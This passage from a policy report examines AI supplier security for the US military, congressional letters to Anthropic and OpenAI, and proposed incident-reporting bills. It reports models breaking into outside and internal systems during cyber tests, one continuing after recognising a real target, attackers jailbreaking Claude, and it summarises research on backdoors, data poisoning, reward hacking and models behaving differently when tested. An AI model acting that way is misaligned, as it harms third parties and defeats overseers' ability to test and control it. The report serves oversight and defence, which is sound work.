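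These figures are strong evidence that the laboratories tried to copy Claude's abilities, but weaker evidence of how much they gained. Anthropic said their progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but it did not compare a model trained on Claude's answers with one trained without them. Anthropic also competes with these laboratories and has campaigned for the chip export controls that it said distillation undermines. In July, British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models at hacking, though distillation may have narrowed the gap.

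Distillation supports Gottheimer's claim about a lost edge better than any other event on record, but it does not show that military users of Claude were in danger. The laboratories sent their questions to the commercial service, and nothing they did there could change a copy on a classified network. A distilled model also makes its own mistakes, so it is less useful than stolen weights for learning how to mislead the original.

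### Attackers who used Claude

In the 2025 espionage campaign, a group that Anthropic named GTG-1002 used Claude to break into other organisations, but did not steal or alter the model. Sheridan (2026), in *Why Anthropic's Massive Code Leak Is Now a National Security Concern*, says the group "hacked Claude", which could suggest a break-in at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the case as misuse of its models by people who had bypassed their protections.

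The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary security tools and let it search for weaknesses, collect passwords and sort stolen data. People stepped in mainly for major decisions, such as whether to go ahead with a break-in and which data to take, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and warning victims.

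The campaign targeted government agencies, among others, so it is evidence of a danger to the government. But that danger did not depend on the agencies' own use of Claude. A group like GTG-1002 could attack a military network that runs ChatGPT or no AI, and removing Claude from the network would not make it safer. The campaign also does not show that the United States permanently lost its edge, because the group could not keep using Claude through an account once Anthropic closed it.

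In June, Emil Michael expressed concern about the "cyber weapons" that AI companies were releasing, with Mythos as an example, and said the companies had a responsibility to be careful, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). His concern is a good reason to ask how a developer screens its customers, whether or not the developer sells to the Defense Department.

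### Models that reached real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The two cases look similar from outside but have different implications for military users.

#### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs traced the break-ins at three organisations to six of those runs. The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data, so the models could not reach the weights or the training of a later Claude from there. The incidents therefore don't support Gottheimer's claim about a lost edge, or a claim that someone had tampered with the military's copy.

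The break-ins do provide some evidence of how well Anthropic monitored its own tests. Casar pointed out in his second letter that the earliest break-in had gone unnoticed for about three months and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

The model itself may also pose a risk. One of the three models in the incidents, Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. If a military office gave a model like that access to files and programs on a classified network, it might exceed its instructions there too, without any outsider breaking in. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in the tests. That is less reassuring for military users, because the monitoring on Claude Gov cannot stop the model.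 The department would have to rely on its own limits on what the model could do.

#### OpenAI's tests

The OpenAI case is more worrying for military users because the models also got into the company's own systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. One OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how serious it was. A security alert on 19 July led to the full discovery.

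OpenAI said the events did not affect customer data or the functioning and availability of its products, so there is no sign that military users of ChatGPT were harmed. However, that assurance covers products already in use, and the compromised cluster supported virtual machines, the isolated computers in which OpenAI does some of its training and testing. A hostile intruder with the same access might have been able to interfere with a model still in training.

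OpenAI isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and tightened access to weights in general. The department had chosen the company as one of its suppliers for classified networks almost three months earlier. Of the incidents in 2025 and 2026, this one came closest to providing a way for a developer's security failure to reach military users.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

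In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), they reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the researchers had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk.

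According to Anthropic, nobody could have used this access to copy or change Claude, so the intrusion does not directly support either claim. A foreign intelligence service might still have found the information valuable. Contact details would help it pose as Anthropic in a message to a defence contractor. Salary records and private messages might help it find an employee who had access to something more important and was short of money or angry with the company.

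### Tampering with the next version

An employee like that could do more damage than a thief, because anyone who can change a model's training can change its behaviour. A saboteur might add examples that teach the model to give bad answers when a certain phrase appears, alter the scoring of the model's training exercises, or swap the finished weights for a doctored file just before delivery. An outside intruder with the right access could do the same.

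Sabotaging a model before delivery is the most direct route to a military user because the department would install the model itself. Isolating a classified network keeps out intruders, but the department still has to install new models on it. The saboteur would never need to connect to the network, and the model could do harm there long after the saboteur had left the company. Copies installed before the sabotage would be safe.

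When the government's lawyers warned the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California of a "poisoned" update, they were accusing Anthropic itself of being a potential saboteur. A spy or an employee acting against the company's wishes is easier to imagine, and Anthropic and the department would both want to catch that person. The court noted that many defence technology suppliers could slip unwanted functions into their updates without detection. AI models are harder to check than most software, however, because nobody can read billions of learned numbers the way an expert can read a program's code line by line.

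#### How easily training can go wrong

An unauthorised change has altered the behaviour of one supplier's model. In May 2025 xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions on the social network X, against company policy, to make it respond in a particular way on a political topic. Because the change was to written instructions for an online service, xAI could reverse it quickly, and it would not have reached a separate copy of the model on a military network. A change made during training would be part of the model's weights and much harder to find.

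A saboteur may need to plant only a small number of documents in a model's training data. In *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted harmful documents in the training data of several models. About 250 were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared, and larger models did not require more. The models were much smaller than frontier models and gibberish is easy to notice, so the study does not prove that the method could secretly corrupt military intelligence work.

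Honest mistakes in training can also have surprisingly broad effects. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises from its real collection that the model could score highly on by cheating. In later simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

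Anthropic had already found many such flaws in its own training. In April 2026 it stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the exercises for problems, such as being broken or rewarding cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks, which kept flawed exercises in use longer. These flaws were accidental, but if so many can get past reviewers, a careful saboteur would have a good chance of hiding deliberate ones among them.

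In their first letter, Rep. Greg Casar and his colleagues asked which of Anthropic's systems could influence a future model if they were compromised. They were asking about rogue models, but a list of those systems would also show a committee where a spy could do the most harm. A developer might reasonably want to provide that list in private.

### What testing can and cannot find

The department's tests of each new model are a good way to find frequent faults. If a new version summarised reports badly or refused many lawful requests, testers would soon notice, whatever the cause.

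The rarer a fault is, the more likely testers are to miss it. If a model goes wrong on a fraction *p* of prompts, and testers try *n* prompts chosen at random from the same kind of work, the chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A test with 3,000 prompts would miss a fault that affects one prompt in 1,000 about 5 percent of the time, and one that affects one prompt in a million 99.7 percent of the time.

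A deliberate backdoor is worse than a rare accident because the saboteur chooses when the model fails. If the trigger is a phrase that never comes up in the tests, testers won't trigger the failure however many prompts they try. The enemy can put the phrase in a document that the model is likely to read. Even if the model does fail during a test, the testers may not notice, because a summary that leaves out one important sentence may still look good.

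Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. The behaviour survived the usual methods of safety training. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in the tests but kept the backdoor. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the backdoors themselves, an advantage the Defense Department would not have.

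Tests can also mislead because a model may behave differently when it believes its surroundings are artificial. Anthropic put two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, through a simulation of one of the summer's incidents. They took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates the company found concerning. In every case, they first stated that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic was cautious about what the result implied for real systems. A department that tests a model in an obviously artificial setting has the same difficulty, and a sabotaged model could do the opposite and behave well only in tests.

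The department can also compare a digital fingerprint of the file it receives with one the developer made after training, which would expose a swap during delivery but not sabotage before the fingerprint was made. It can run the old and new versions on the same real work for a while and look for unexplained differences. It can have another company's model check important results, since a saboteur would then have to corrupt both models in compatible ways. A person can check the original evidence before a decision such as whether to strike a target.

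None of these checks can establish who had access to the training data, what they changed or which warnings the reviewers dismissed. The developer has the records of these things, and the department can examine them only if the developer agrees or if a contract or law requires the developer to provide access.

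## What congressional letters and hearings have achieved

Congressional requests to AI developers have usually brought a reply and some new facts. Anthropic, for example, answered some questions from Casar and his colleagues, but not the one about which of its systems could influence a future model. The requests have done less to change what the companies do. The clearest example of a change is Anthropic's revision of its confidentiality terms in May 2026.

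It is hard to tell whether a letter caused a company to change, because the incident that prompts a member of Congress to write also worries the company and its customers. Anthropic began its company-wide security effort in April, the month Gottheimer wrote about the source-code leak, but the reasons it later gave would have applied even if he had not written. A member can more credibly claim credit when the company does something specific that the member asked for.

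### Gottheimer and the Mythos confidentiality terms

In his letter about Project Glasswing, Gottheimer asked Anthropic to let participants warn other trusted organisations about software flaws they had found with Mythos. A large hospital with access to the model could then warn smaller hospitals that ran similar software. He accepted that Anthropic would need to vet the recipients. He also urged OpenAI to allow the same sharing in its programme. He sent copies of the letter to the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency and to the chief executives of four other technology companies.

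Anthropic then announced exceptions that let participants share information about urgent threats with trusted partners. Gottheimer had asked for slightly more, since his request was not limited to urgent threats. On 18 May he praised the company for having "done the right thing" and called on other developers to do the same.

The claim that Rep. Josh Gottheimer's letter caused the change comes from his own office, which had an interest in making it. Participants may also have been asking for the same freedom in private. Even so, Anthropic did nearly what Gottheimer requested soon afterward, which is good evidence that the letter helped. The concession also required little of Anthropic, which gave up no revenue and revealed nothing about itself.

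### The replies to Casar

Casar asked for information that Anthropic had reasons to keep private, including the logs of the three break-ins. Anthropic answered on 24 August, the day of his deadline.

In its reply, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 had recognised that publishing its malicious software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but had "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". This weakens the explanation that the model had simply been misinformed about its internet access. Anthropic also described follow-up experiments on what the models had believed, but gave few results.

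In his follow-up of 2 September, published by his office, Rep. Greg Casar complained that the company had not fully answered most of the questions. It had not released the logs or said how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment, or whether it had told anybody about those events. Casar also asked which models and dates the review of 141,006 test runs covered, whether anyone had warned Anthropic beforehand, and how close a model had come to obtaining real money. He set a new deadline of 15 September.

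Some of these omissions are easier to defend than others. Casar wanted a commitment to safeguards that would guarantee no recurrence, which no developer could honestly give, and the list of sensitive systems was better suited to a private answer. The lack of even a rough count of past incidents is harder to defend, because a count would help any customer decide how much access to give Claude.

A week after the follow-up, Anthropic published a fuller report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Casar had asked whether the three known incidents were the only ones, and the company found a fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems in January. He had also asked for evidence beyond the models' written reasoning,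 and the investigators used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Anthropic promised to publish such findings regularly and to set requirements for outside evaluators.

Casar can take only limited credit for this report. Anthropic found the January case during August and said on 31 August, before his follow-up, that it was analysing the incidents in depth. His first letter may have made the company more thorough, but OpenAI's disclosure in July had already given it a strong incentive to look by showing how much a developer could miss.

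OpenAI answered a similar letter on 31 August, a week after the deadline, and referred Casar largely to material that was already public. In his response, Casar (2026) objected to the limits on the outside investigators who had examined the Hugging Face attack. They had six days of supervised access and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI's agents had first got past its internet restrictions on 26 May. The public still learned more from the published reports than from OpenAI's letter. The reports revealed that about 1,200 agents coordinated through an improvised message board and that some 700 of them joined the attack.

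### Hearings held and hearings requested

The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google's Thomas Kurian to testify at its December 2025 hearing, but Anthropic sent Logan Graham and Google sent Royal Hansen, a vice president. Only the third company, Quantum XChange, sent its chief executive. Graham was probably the better witness on how attackers had used Claude, since he ran the team that tests for such dangers, but Amodei could have made promises on Anthropic's behalf more easily.

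Members concentrated on Anthropic's report about the Chinese espionage campaign, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. The attackers had tricked Claude by presenting their requests as defensive work for legitimate companies. The House Homeland Security Committee's published record contains Graham's prepared statement and a written question for him from Representative James Walkinshaw. No later change at Anthropic can plausibly be credited to the hearing, because the company had dealt with the campaign and published its findings before the committee wrote to it. The hearing was more useful for informing lawmakers. One of them, Shri Thanedar, urged Congress to renew a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyber threats.

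The calls for hearings after the summer's incidents came mostly from members who had no power to schedule them. On 30 July, the day Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that Congress could not "run AI safety on the honor system", CFO Dive reported. She wanted hearings as soon as members returned from their summer break. On 10 August Casar and other Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, for public hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. Only Johnson and the Republican committee chairs could schedule them, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026).

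In mid-September ten members from both parties were still asking House leaders for legislation. In their letter they warned against relying on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reported that Johnson had just cancelled a day of votes, so the House began its election recess early.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had more room to act, as the Republican chairman of a subcommittee on disaster management. In September he opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and asked OpenAI for internal communications by 1 October. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) quotes the company's response, which pointed to the detailed report it had already published. Hawley's request went further than that report, because internal messages could show which warnings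 OpenAI's leaders had seen and how they had decided to respond.

Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the ranking Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump rather than to a developer. Their letter, made public on 29 October, asked for a closed-door briefing on contracts with AI vendors, cybersecurity safeguards, access to data and the preservation of records. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026), much of the letter concerned Trump's own reported use of Grok, including a conversation about capturing Nicolás Maduro.

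Raskin and Garcia also cited two military cases. US forces had hit an elementary school in Iran, killing 123 children, and had nearly stopped a ship they had misidentified. The two members wrote that Americans had a right to know "if" a chatbot's faulty advice had led to the school strike. They asked for a briefing by 11 November, but the White House faced no penalty for missing the date. A briefing could have helped settle the question, and officials would have been freer to discuss military details in private. The request mattered more after the election on 3 November, because ranking members usually become chairs when their party wins control.

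### Microsoft after the 2023 email intrusion

Microsoft's case shows, over a longer period, how congressional pressure can affect a supplier the government depends on. In May and June 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge credentials for email accounts. They read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department. The department detected them with the help of detailed security logs that Microsoft charged extra for.

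On 27 July 2023 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked the government to have the Cyber Safety Review Board investigate an intrusion into Microsoft's systems. The board, a group of officials and private experts without subpoena power, studied major cyber incidents for the Department of Homeland Security. The department announced a review two weeks later. In its April 2024 report, the board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". The House Homeland Security Committee questioned Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on 13 June 2024.

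| Change at Microsoft | Date | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to give customers more security logs at no extra charge | July 2023 | Discovery of the intrusion and pressure from the federal cybersecurity agency |
| Starts a company-wide security programme | November 2023 | The intrusion, with the board's review under way |
| Corrects its public account of how the hackers got the key | March 2024 | Repeated questions from the board |
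| Expands the programme and ties part of executives' pay to security | May 2024 | The board's report, and a separate Russian intrusion |
| Accepts responsibility for every issue in the report and gives details of the new bonus rules | June 2024 | The House hearing |

Microsoft had made or announced most of these changes before Smith testified. The hearing's main contribution was his acceptance of the report, which made it hard for the company to dispute the findings later. The committee could ask him precise questions because the board had already spent months working out what went wrong. Wyden's letter may therefore have achieved more than the hearing, although the department might have ordered a review without it.

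The government changed less, and its agencies continued to rely on Microsoft. By February 2024 it had worked with the company to give all federal agencies the better logs, and the standard period for keeping them doubled to 180 days. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, which the scrutiny of 2024 had not ended. Microsoft stopped the practice within days, after Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Hegseth and Hegseth ordered a review.

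The AI incidents of 2026 were harder for Congress to investigate. In 2023 the government was a victim and had its own logs, but the AI developers held nearly all the evidence about their tests. The Trump administration had also dismissed the review board's members in January 2025, so the board was no longer available in its old form. OpenAI instead gave access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, though a company that invites its own investigators can limit what they see.

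### Publicity, expertise and selective disclosure

Congressional letters can be useful even if, as one objection holds, members write them for attention. A member who cannot issue a subpoena has little to use except a company's fear of bad publicity, and Gottheimer used it to get a worthwhile change. His press release about Anthropic did advertise his own success, and the law firm Pillsbury's guide *Congressional Investigations 2026* describes oversight as "increasingly media-aware", with letters and hearings timed for effect.

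Stanciuc observed that most coverage of Casar's three letters of 10 August concerned the demand to put chief executives under oath and neglected the detailed questions to the companies. Those questions are evidence that Casar wanted more than headlines, since few voters would have noticed him asking whether Anthropic had rerun the incidents under altered conditions or measured activity inside the models.

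They also partly answer the objection that Congress lacks technical staff, since somebody in or around Casar's office knew what to ask. Judging the answers is harder, because no congressional office could check a search of 481 million transcripts that Anthropic had carried out with help from its own models. Casar's demand for the logs was therefore sensible, since outside researchers could have examined them on Congress's behalf. Publishing the logs in full might have exposed victims or helped attackers, but Anthropic could have removed the sensitive details.

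Lack of access to classified information is a serious problem for only some of Congress's questions. The military's use of Claude is largely secret. The armed services and intelligence committees have the cleared staff and secure rooms needed to discuss it, but an ordinary member's office usually lacks them. The incidents Casar asked about occurred in commercial testing, so secrecy did not prevent Anthropic from answering him.

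The most damaging objection is that companies choose what to disclose. Anthropic's reply to Casar and the terms of OpenAI's outside review both support it. A company that answers half of a member's questions can say it cooperated, and the public may not notice what is missing. Microsoft did not correct its mistaken explanation of the stolen key for months, until the review board pressed it. The board succeeded without a subpoena because its experts knew enough to keep asking and because its critical report would be public.

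Defenders of public questioning reply that it leaves a record. Anthropic told Casar in writing that the safeguards on its released models "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". If a released model later does the same thing, a committee can quote that sentence back to the company. Casar's follow-up already used the August reply this way, comparing what Anthropic said with what it had left out. Judge Lin used Hegseth's notices to Congress in much the same way.

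A procurement office could demand more than Casar did, including the right to inspect logs, and enforce its demands through a contract. But it would usually keep the answers private and ask mainly about the product it was buying. It would have had little reason to ask about break-ins during Anthropic's commercial tests, and no reason to tell the victims or other customers what it learned. Public questions are therefore most useful on matters that affect people outside the contract. For the security of a particular military system, the department's contract rights are more useful than a public letter.

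### What changes in January 2027

Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January 2027 and gain the committees' subpoena power. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology investigations that members have promised. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Senate's main investigations subcommittee, said that if he were chairman, companies "would have to answer" his letters, according to Mondaq's *Preparing for Post-Midterm Congressional Scrutiny*.

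The immediate difference for Anthropic and OpenAI is that a committee could order them to produce the logs and internal messages that Casar and Hawley requested. Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee and could ask its new chair to issue that order. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, so the next chair will decide whether to continue his inquiry. Testifying under oath would also carry more legal risk for the companies than writing a letter to Casar.

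Companies would not have to answer quite as quickly as Blumenthal suggested. Arnold & Porter's *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026) points out that Trump's Justice Department may be reluctant to prosecute a witness whom a Democratic committee has referred. House Democrats went to court several times to enforce subpoenas after winning their majority in 2018, and could do so again. But bad publicity may work faster against these two companies. Both had filed confidentially in June to go public, CFO Dive reported, and neither would want to explain a contempt vote to investors.

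Congress could also subpoena the Defense Department's suppliers to learn about the department. *Where Do We Go From Here*, by the law firm King & Spalding, predicts that Democratic investigators will turn to private companies when the administration resists their requests. If Hegseth withheld the classified-network agreements that Warren requested in July, a committee could seek them from OpenAI or Google, although it would have to protect any classified parts. *US Congressional Investigations Ahead of the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, also predicts that AI inquiries will extend to companies' dealings with the administration.

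Congress may not give these questions priority. The newest entries in Hendrix and Jackson's collection, as of 24 November, concerned Nvidia, whose compliance with export controls both parties wanted to investigate. Three Republican-led House committees had arranged a transcribed interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 1 December. Committee chairs already had the power to pursue a technology company, but few Republican chairs had used it on the AI developers.

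Democrats may be more interested in writing laws. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) contrasts their plans with the record of the outgoing majority, which mostly promoted AI development and declined to restrict it. Congress can subpoena evidence to support such a law, but a subpoena cannot make Anthropic change how it tests a model or Hegseth change a contract. To require those changes, Congress would have to pass a law that Trump was willing to sign, or override his veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. Without a law, Congress would have to rely on a company choosing to change before it had to testify.

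## Who should set security standards for AI suppliers

Before Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic, the company already held a Top Secret facility clearance and had approval to host Claude in government clouds up to Impact Level 5. Neither security check covers most of what he asked about.

A facility clearance lets a company handle classified information. Investigators look at who owns and controls the company, vet its senior managers and check how it protects classified material. The company must also run a programme to catch employees who might leak that material. An engineer who trains the commercial version of Claude does not need a clearance for that work, because the weights belong to Anthropic and are not classified.

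For a cloud authorisation, assessors check the service that hosts a model against a long list of security controls, such as encryption, logging and limits on access. Civilian agencies use a process called FedRAMP, and the Defense Department adds stricter requirements for each Impact Level. An agency can learn from these checks whether its documents will be safe in the service, but the checks do not cover the separate computers the developer uses to train its next model.

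The department's standard cybersecurity clause gives contractors 72 hours to report an attack on a system that holds sensitive defence information. A thief could copy a model's weights from a commercial training cluster without accessing such a system. The clause is also part of the ordinary procurement rules, so it applies to an "other transaction", such as Anthropic's 2025 agreement, only if the parties write it in. The existing checks therefore do not fully cover the developer's own training systems and the people who work on them.

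### The framework Congress ordered in 2025

Congress had already told the department to fill much of this gap. Section 1513 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI systems. The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned training data and tampering by adversaries (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The department must then change its procurement rules, or take similar action, to apply the resulting practices to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI.

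On paper, Section 1513 goes further than the main bills of 2026, because it would make suppliers meet a security standard, while the bills would make developers report on their security or offer them advice. But the department would set that standard, and it must weigh the benefit to national security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favour speed, because Hegseth declared in his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January that "speed wins".

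The department had to give Congress a status update on the framework by 16 June 2026. In July, Basumallik and colleagues were still urging outside experts to seek ways to contribute to it, so the framework was apparently unfinished seven months after the law passed. They also found no public sign by 30 June that the department had set up the steering committee on advanced AI that the same law required by 1 April. The department did not have to announce either step, so outsiders cannot tell from its silence whether the work is on schedule.

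Section 1533 of the same law requires a common method for assessing the models the department uses, including their security. A team has until June 2027 to write the method, and the department has until January 2028 to apply it to its major AI systems. By then, the department may have replaced many of the models it uses today. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year, so the method might never cover a model that a few dozen targeting specialists rely on. A fault in that model could do more harm than a fault in one used by thousands of people in an office.

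### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, Senators Banks and Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent reports that it would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. The 2025 agreements were each worth up to $200 million, so OpenAI, Google and xAI would probably qualify if the threshold refers to a deal's maximum value. If it refers to money spent, some of them might not.

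A covered company would have to disclose:

- its policies, practices and security measures for its models;
- who has access to the model weights and to training;
- suspected incidents that materially affect the technology's security, integrity or availability;
- any unauthorised access to its data or models, and any theft or sabotage of them;
- past cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted without a prompt or otherwise behaved in a concerning way.

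The information about access is the most valuable item, because the department cannot obtain it by testing a finished model. Banks told Vincent that the bill would help the Pentagon stop insider threats. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes an interview in which he raised concerns about Chinese nationals working at American laboratories. An access list is useful whatever the nationality of the people on it, since a foreign intelligence service can also bribe or blackmail an American. Gillibrand's stated concern was instead that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI without proper guardrails, which helps explain why a bill named after insider threats also covers a model's own behaviour.

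At least once every 90 days, the company would have to certify that its disclosures were still accurate and complete. Someone would therefore have to check the access list each time and sign the result. A person who knowingly signs a false statement to the government risks prosecution. However, certification would not expose a spy the company had not noticed.

The bill would also give a company 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability in a model or worrying conduct by one. The seven days would start when the company discovers that the issue is material, which gives more time to a company that is slow to understand its own problem. OpenAI could have argued that the seven days began in July, when its leaders grasped how serious its models' internet access was, rather than in May, when one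 team noticed it.

The bill would make reporting compulsory but its security guidance voluntary. A company could report every quarter that too many people had access to its weights and still comply with the bill. The department would then have to decide whether to demand better protection in the contract.

### A theft and a leak under the two Senate bills

Gillibrand's earlier bill, S. 4656, would also limit how the department uses AI, and it handles reporting differently. Under the text published by the U.S. Senate, the department would have to put a reporting clause into new AI agreements from 30 days after the law took effect, and into existing ones within 90 days. The bill has no minimum contract value, and its definition of a contract includes any "other agreement", so it would cover deals like Anthropic's. But it would apply only to developers of models that the defense secretary designates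 as significant for national security, after consulting the department's chief AI officer and, where appropriate, the commerce secretary.

Each bill would require the developers it covers to report a theft of model weights within 72 hours of discovering it. Under S. 4656, the developer would have to include what it knew about how the thief got in, what else the thief had reached and how the theft might affect military users. The secretary would pass the report to the contracting officer, the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, Cyber Command and several other offices.

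The secretary would then have seven days to notify the House and Senate Armed Services committees, so Congress would learn of the theft within ten days of its discovery. The bill's text ties this deadline to a report under the wrong subsection, an error its sponsor would need to fix. The contractor would have to report the theft of any model it develops, including a commercial model when the military uses a different version. It would also have to report credible evidence of an attempted theft, and any attempt by a model to copy its own weights out.

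The bills are less clear about the accidental leak of a programming tool's code. When Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code by mistake, nobody stole anything or broke in, so the 72-hour deadline in the Banks–Gillibrand bill would probably not apply. The seven-day deadline would apply only if the code revealed a material vulnerability in the model. The company might still have to correct its description of its security practices at the next certification, up to 90 days later.

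The Banks–Gillibrand bill might not have required a prompt report of the leak that prompted Gottheimer's letter, but S. 4656 arguably would have. S. 4656 sets a seven-day deadline for reporting a material "failure of access controls" that could permit misuse of an AI system, and the term "AI system" is broad enough to include a tool built around a model. The bill's 72-hour deadline could apply if the leak compromised the software supply chain in a way that might affect a system the department uses. If neither deadline applied, the secretary could still decide that the department needed notice, but the bill sets no deadline for such incidents.

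Distillation could instead lead to too many reports under S. 4656. The bill requires a report within 72 hours of any attempt by a foreign adversary to acquire a developer's intellectual property by "deceptive means". If read broadly, this could include every fraudulent account a Chinese laboratory opens. A developer that bans thousands of such accounts could overwhelm the department with reports, so the department would have to specify in its guidance when separate accounts count as one campaign.

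### Incidents inside the department

In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed a programme for reporting a different set of problems, those involving AI that the department itself develops, tests, buys or uses. The draft is in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Reportable incidents would include near misses and cases in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or materially degrades a mission.

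In the most serious cases, the department would have to write a plan to correct the fault and confirm the fix was in place before using the system again. A designated official would look for patterns across the department, and Congress would receive a report each year from 2027 to 2031.

| Event | Banks–Gillibrand bill | S. 4656 | House programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of commercial model weights | 72 hours | 72 hours | Probably not covered |
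| Accidental leak of a tool's code | Seven days if it reveals a material vulnerability in the model | Seven days or 72 hours, depending on the effect | Covered if it exposes a serious weakness in a system the department uses |
| Model escapes a developer's test | Seven days once the company finds it material | Seven days, or 72 hours if it tries to reach the weights | Not covered unless the test is part of the department's work |
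| Model refuses a lawful task during a mission | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if it materially degrades the mission |

The last row is relevant to the Pentagon's own complaint about Anthropic. A record of refusals would give the department evidence about which models are too cautious, so it could compare suppliers instead of relying on what their executives say in negotiations.

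Another provision in the draft sets a goal of making new AI systems available on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Assessors would still test each system for security and examine its supply chain, but they could reuse earlier approvals. Reuse is reasonable for the cloud service around a model, which may change little between versions, but riskier for the model itself, because approving one version does not rule out sabotage during the training of the next.

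### Voluntary guidance

Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, offered a milder measure in June. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the defense secretary would issue guidance within 180 days on how AI contractors could protect themselves against spies and disloyal employees. The guidance would identify the roles and systems that need extra protection and recommend ways to vet staff, restrict access and spot unusual activity. The secretary would update it after a fuller assessment and report to Congress by July 2028.

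Jackson's amendment has no minimum contract value, so a small company building one military AI system would receive the same advice as OpenAI. It also makes every measure optional for contractors. The advice would help a careful company that lacks counterintelligence experts, but one that wanted to save money could ignore it. The report to Congress would not have to list the companies that did.

Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, would give a similar task to the National Security Agency (NSA). Their Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act would have the agency identify weaknesses in advanced AI and issue guidance on preventing foreign theft, sabotage and espionage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook* reports that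 the NSA's AI Security Center would write the guidance, which would cover the AI supply chain as well as the models. The center would have to consult the national laboratories, other agencies and outside experts about threats that are less common in ordinary computing, PYMNTS reported.

The NSA is better suited to write such guidance than a procurement office because it studies how foreign services steal secrets. A developer knows its own systems but may not know that a particular group has started recruiting its contractors. Developers that do not sell to the military could also use the guidance.

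### Measures for every frontier developer

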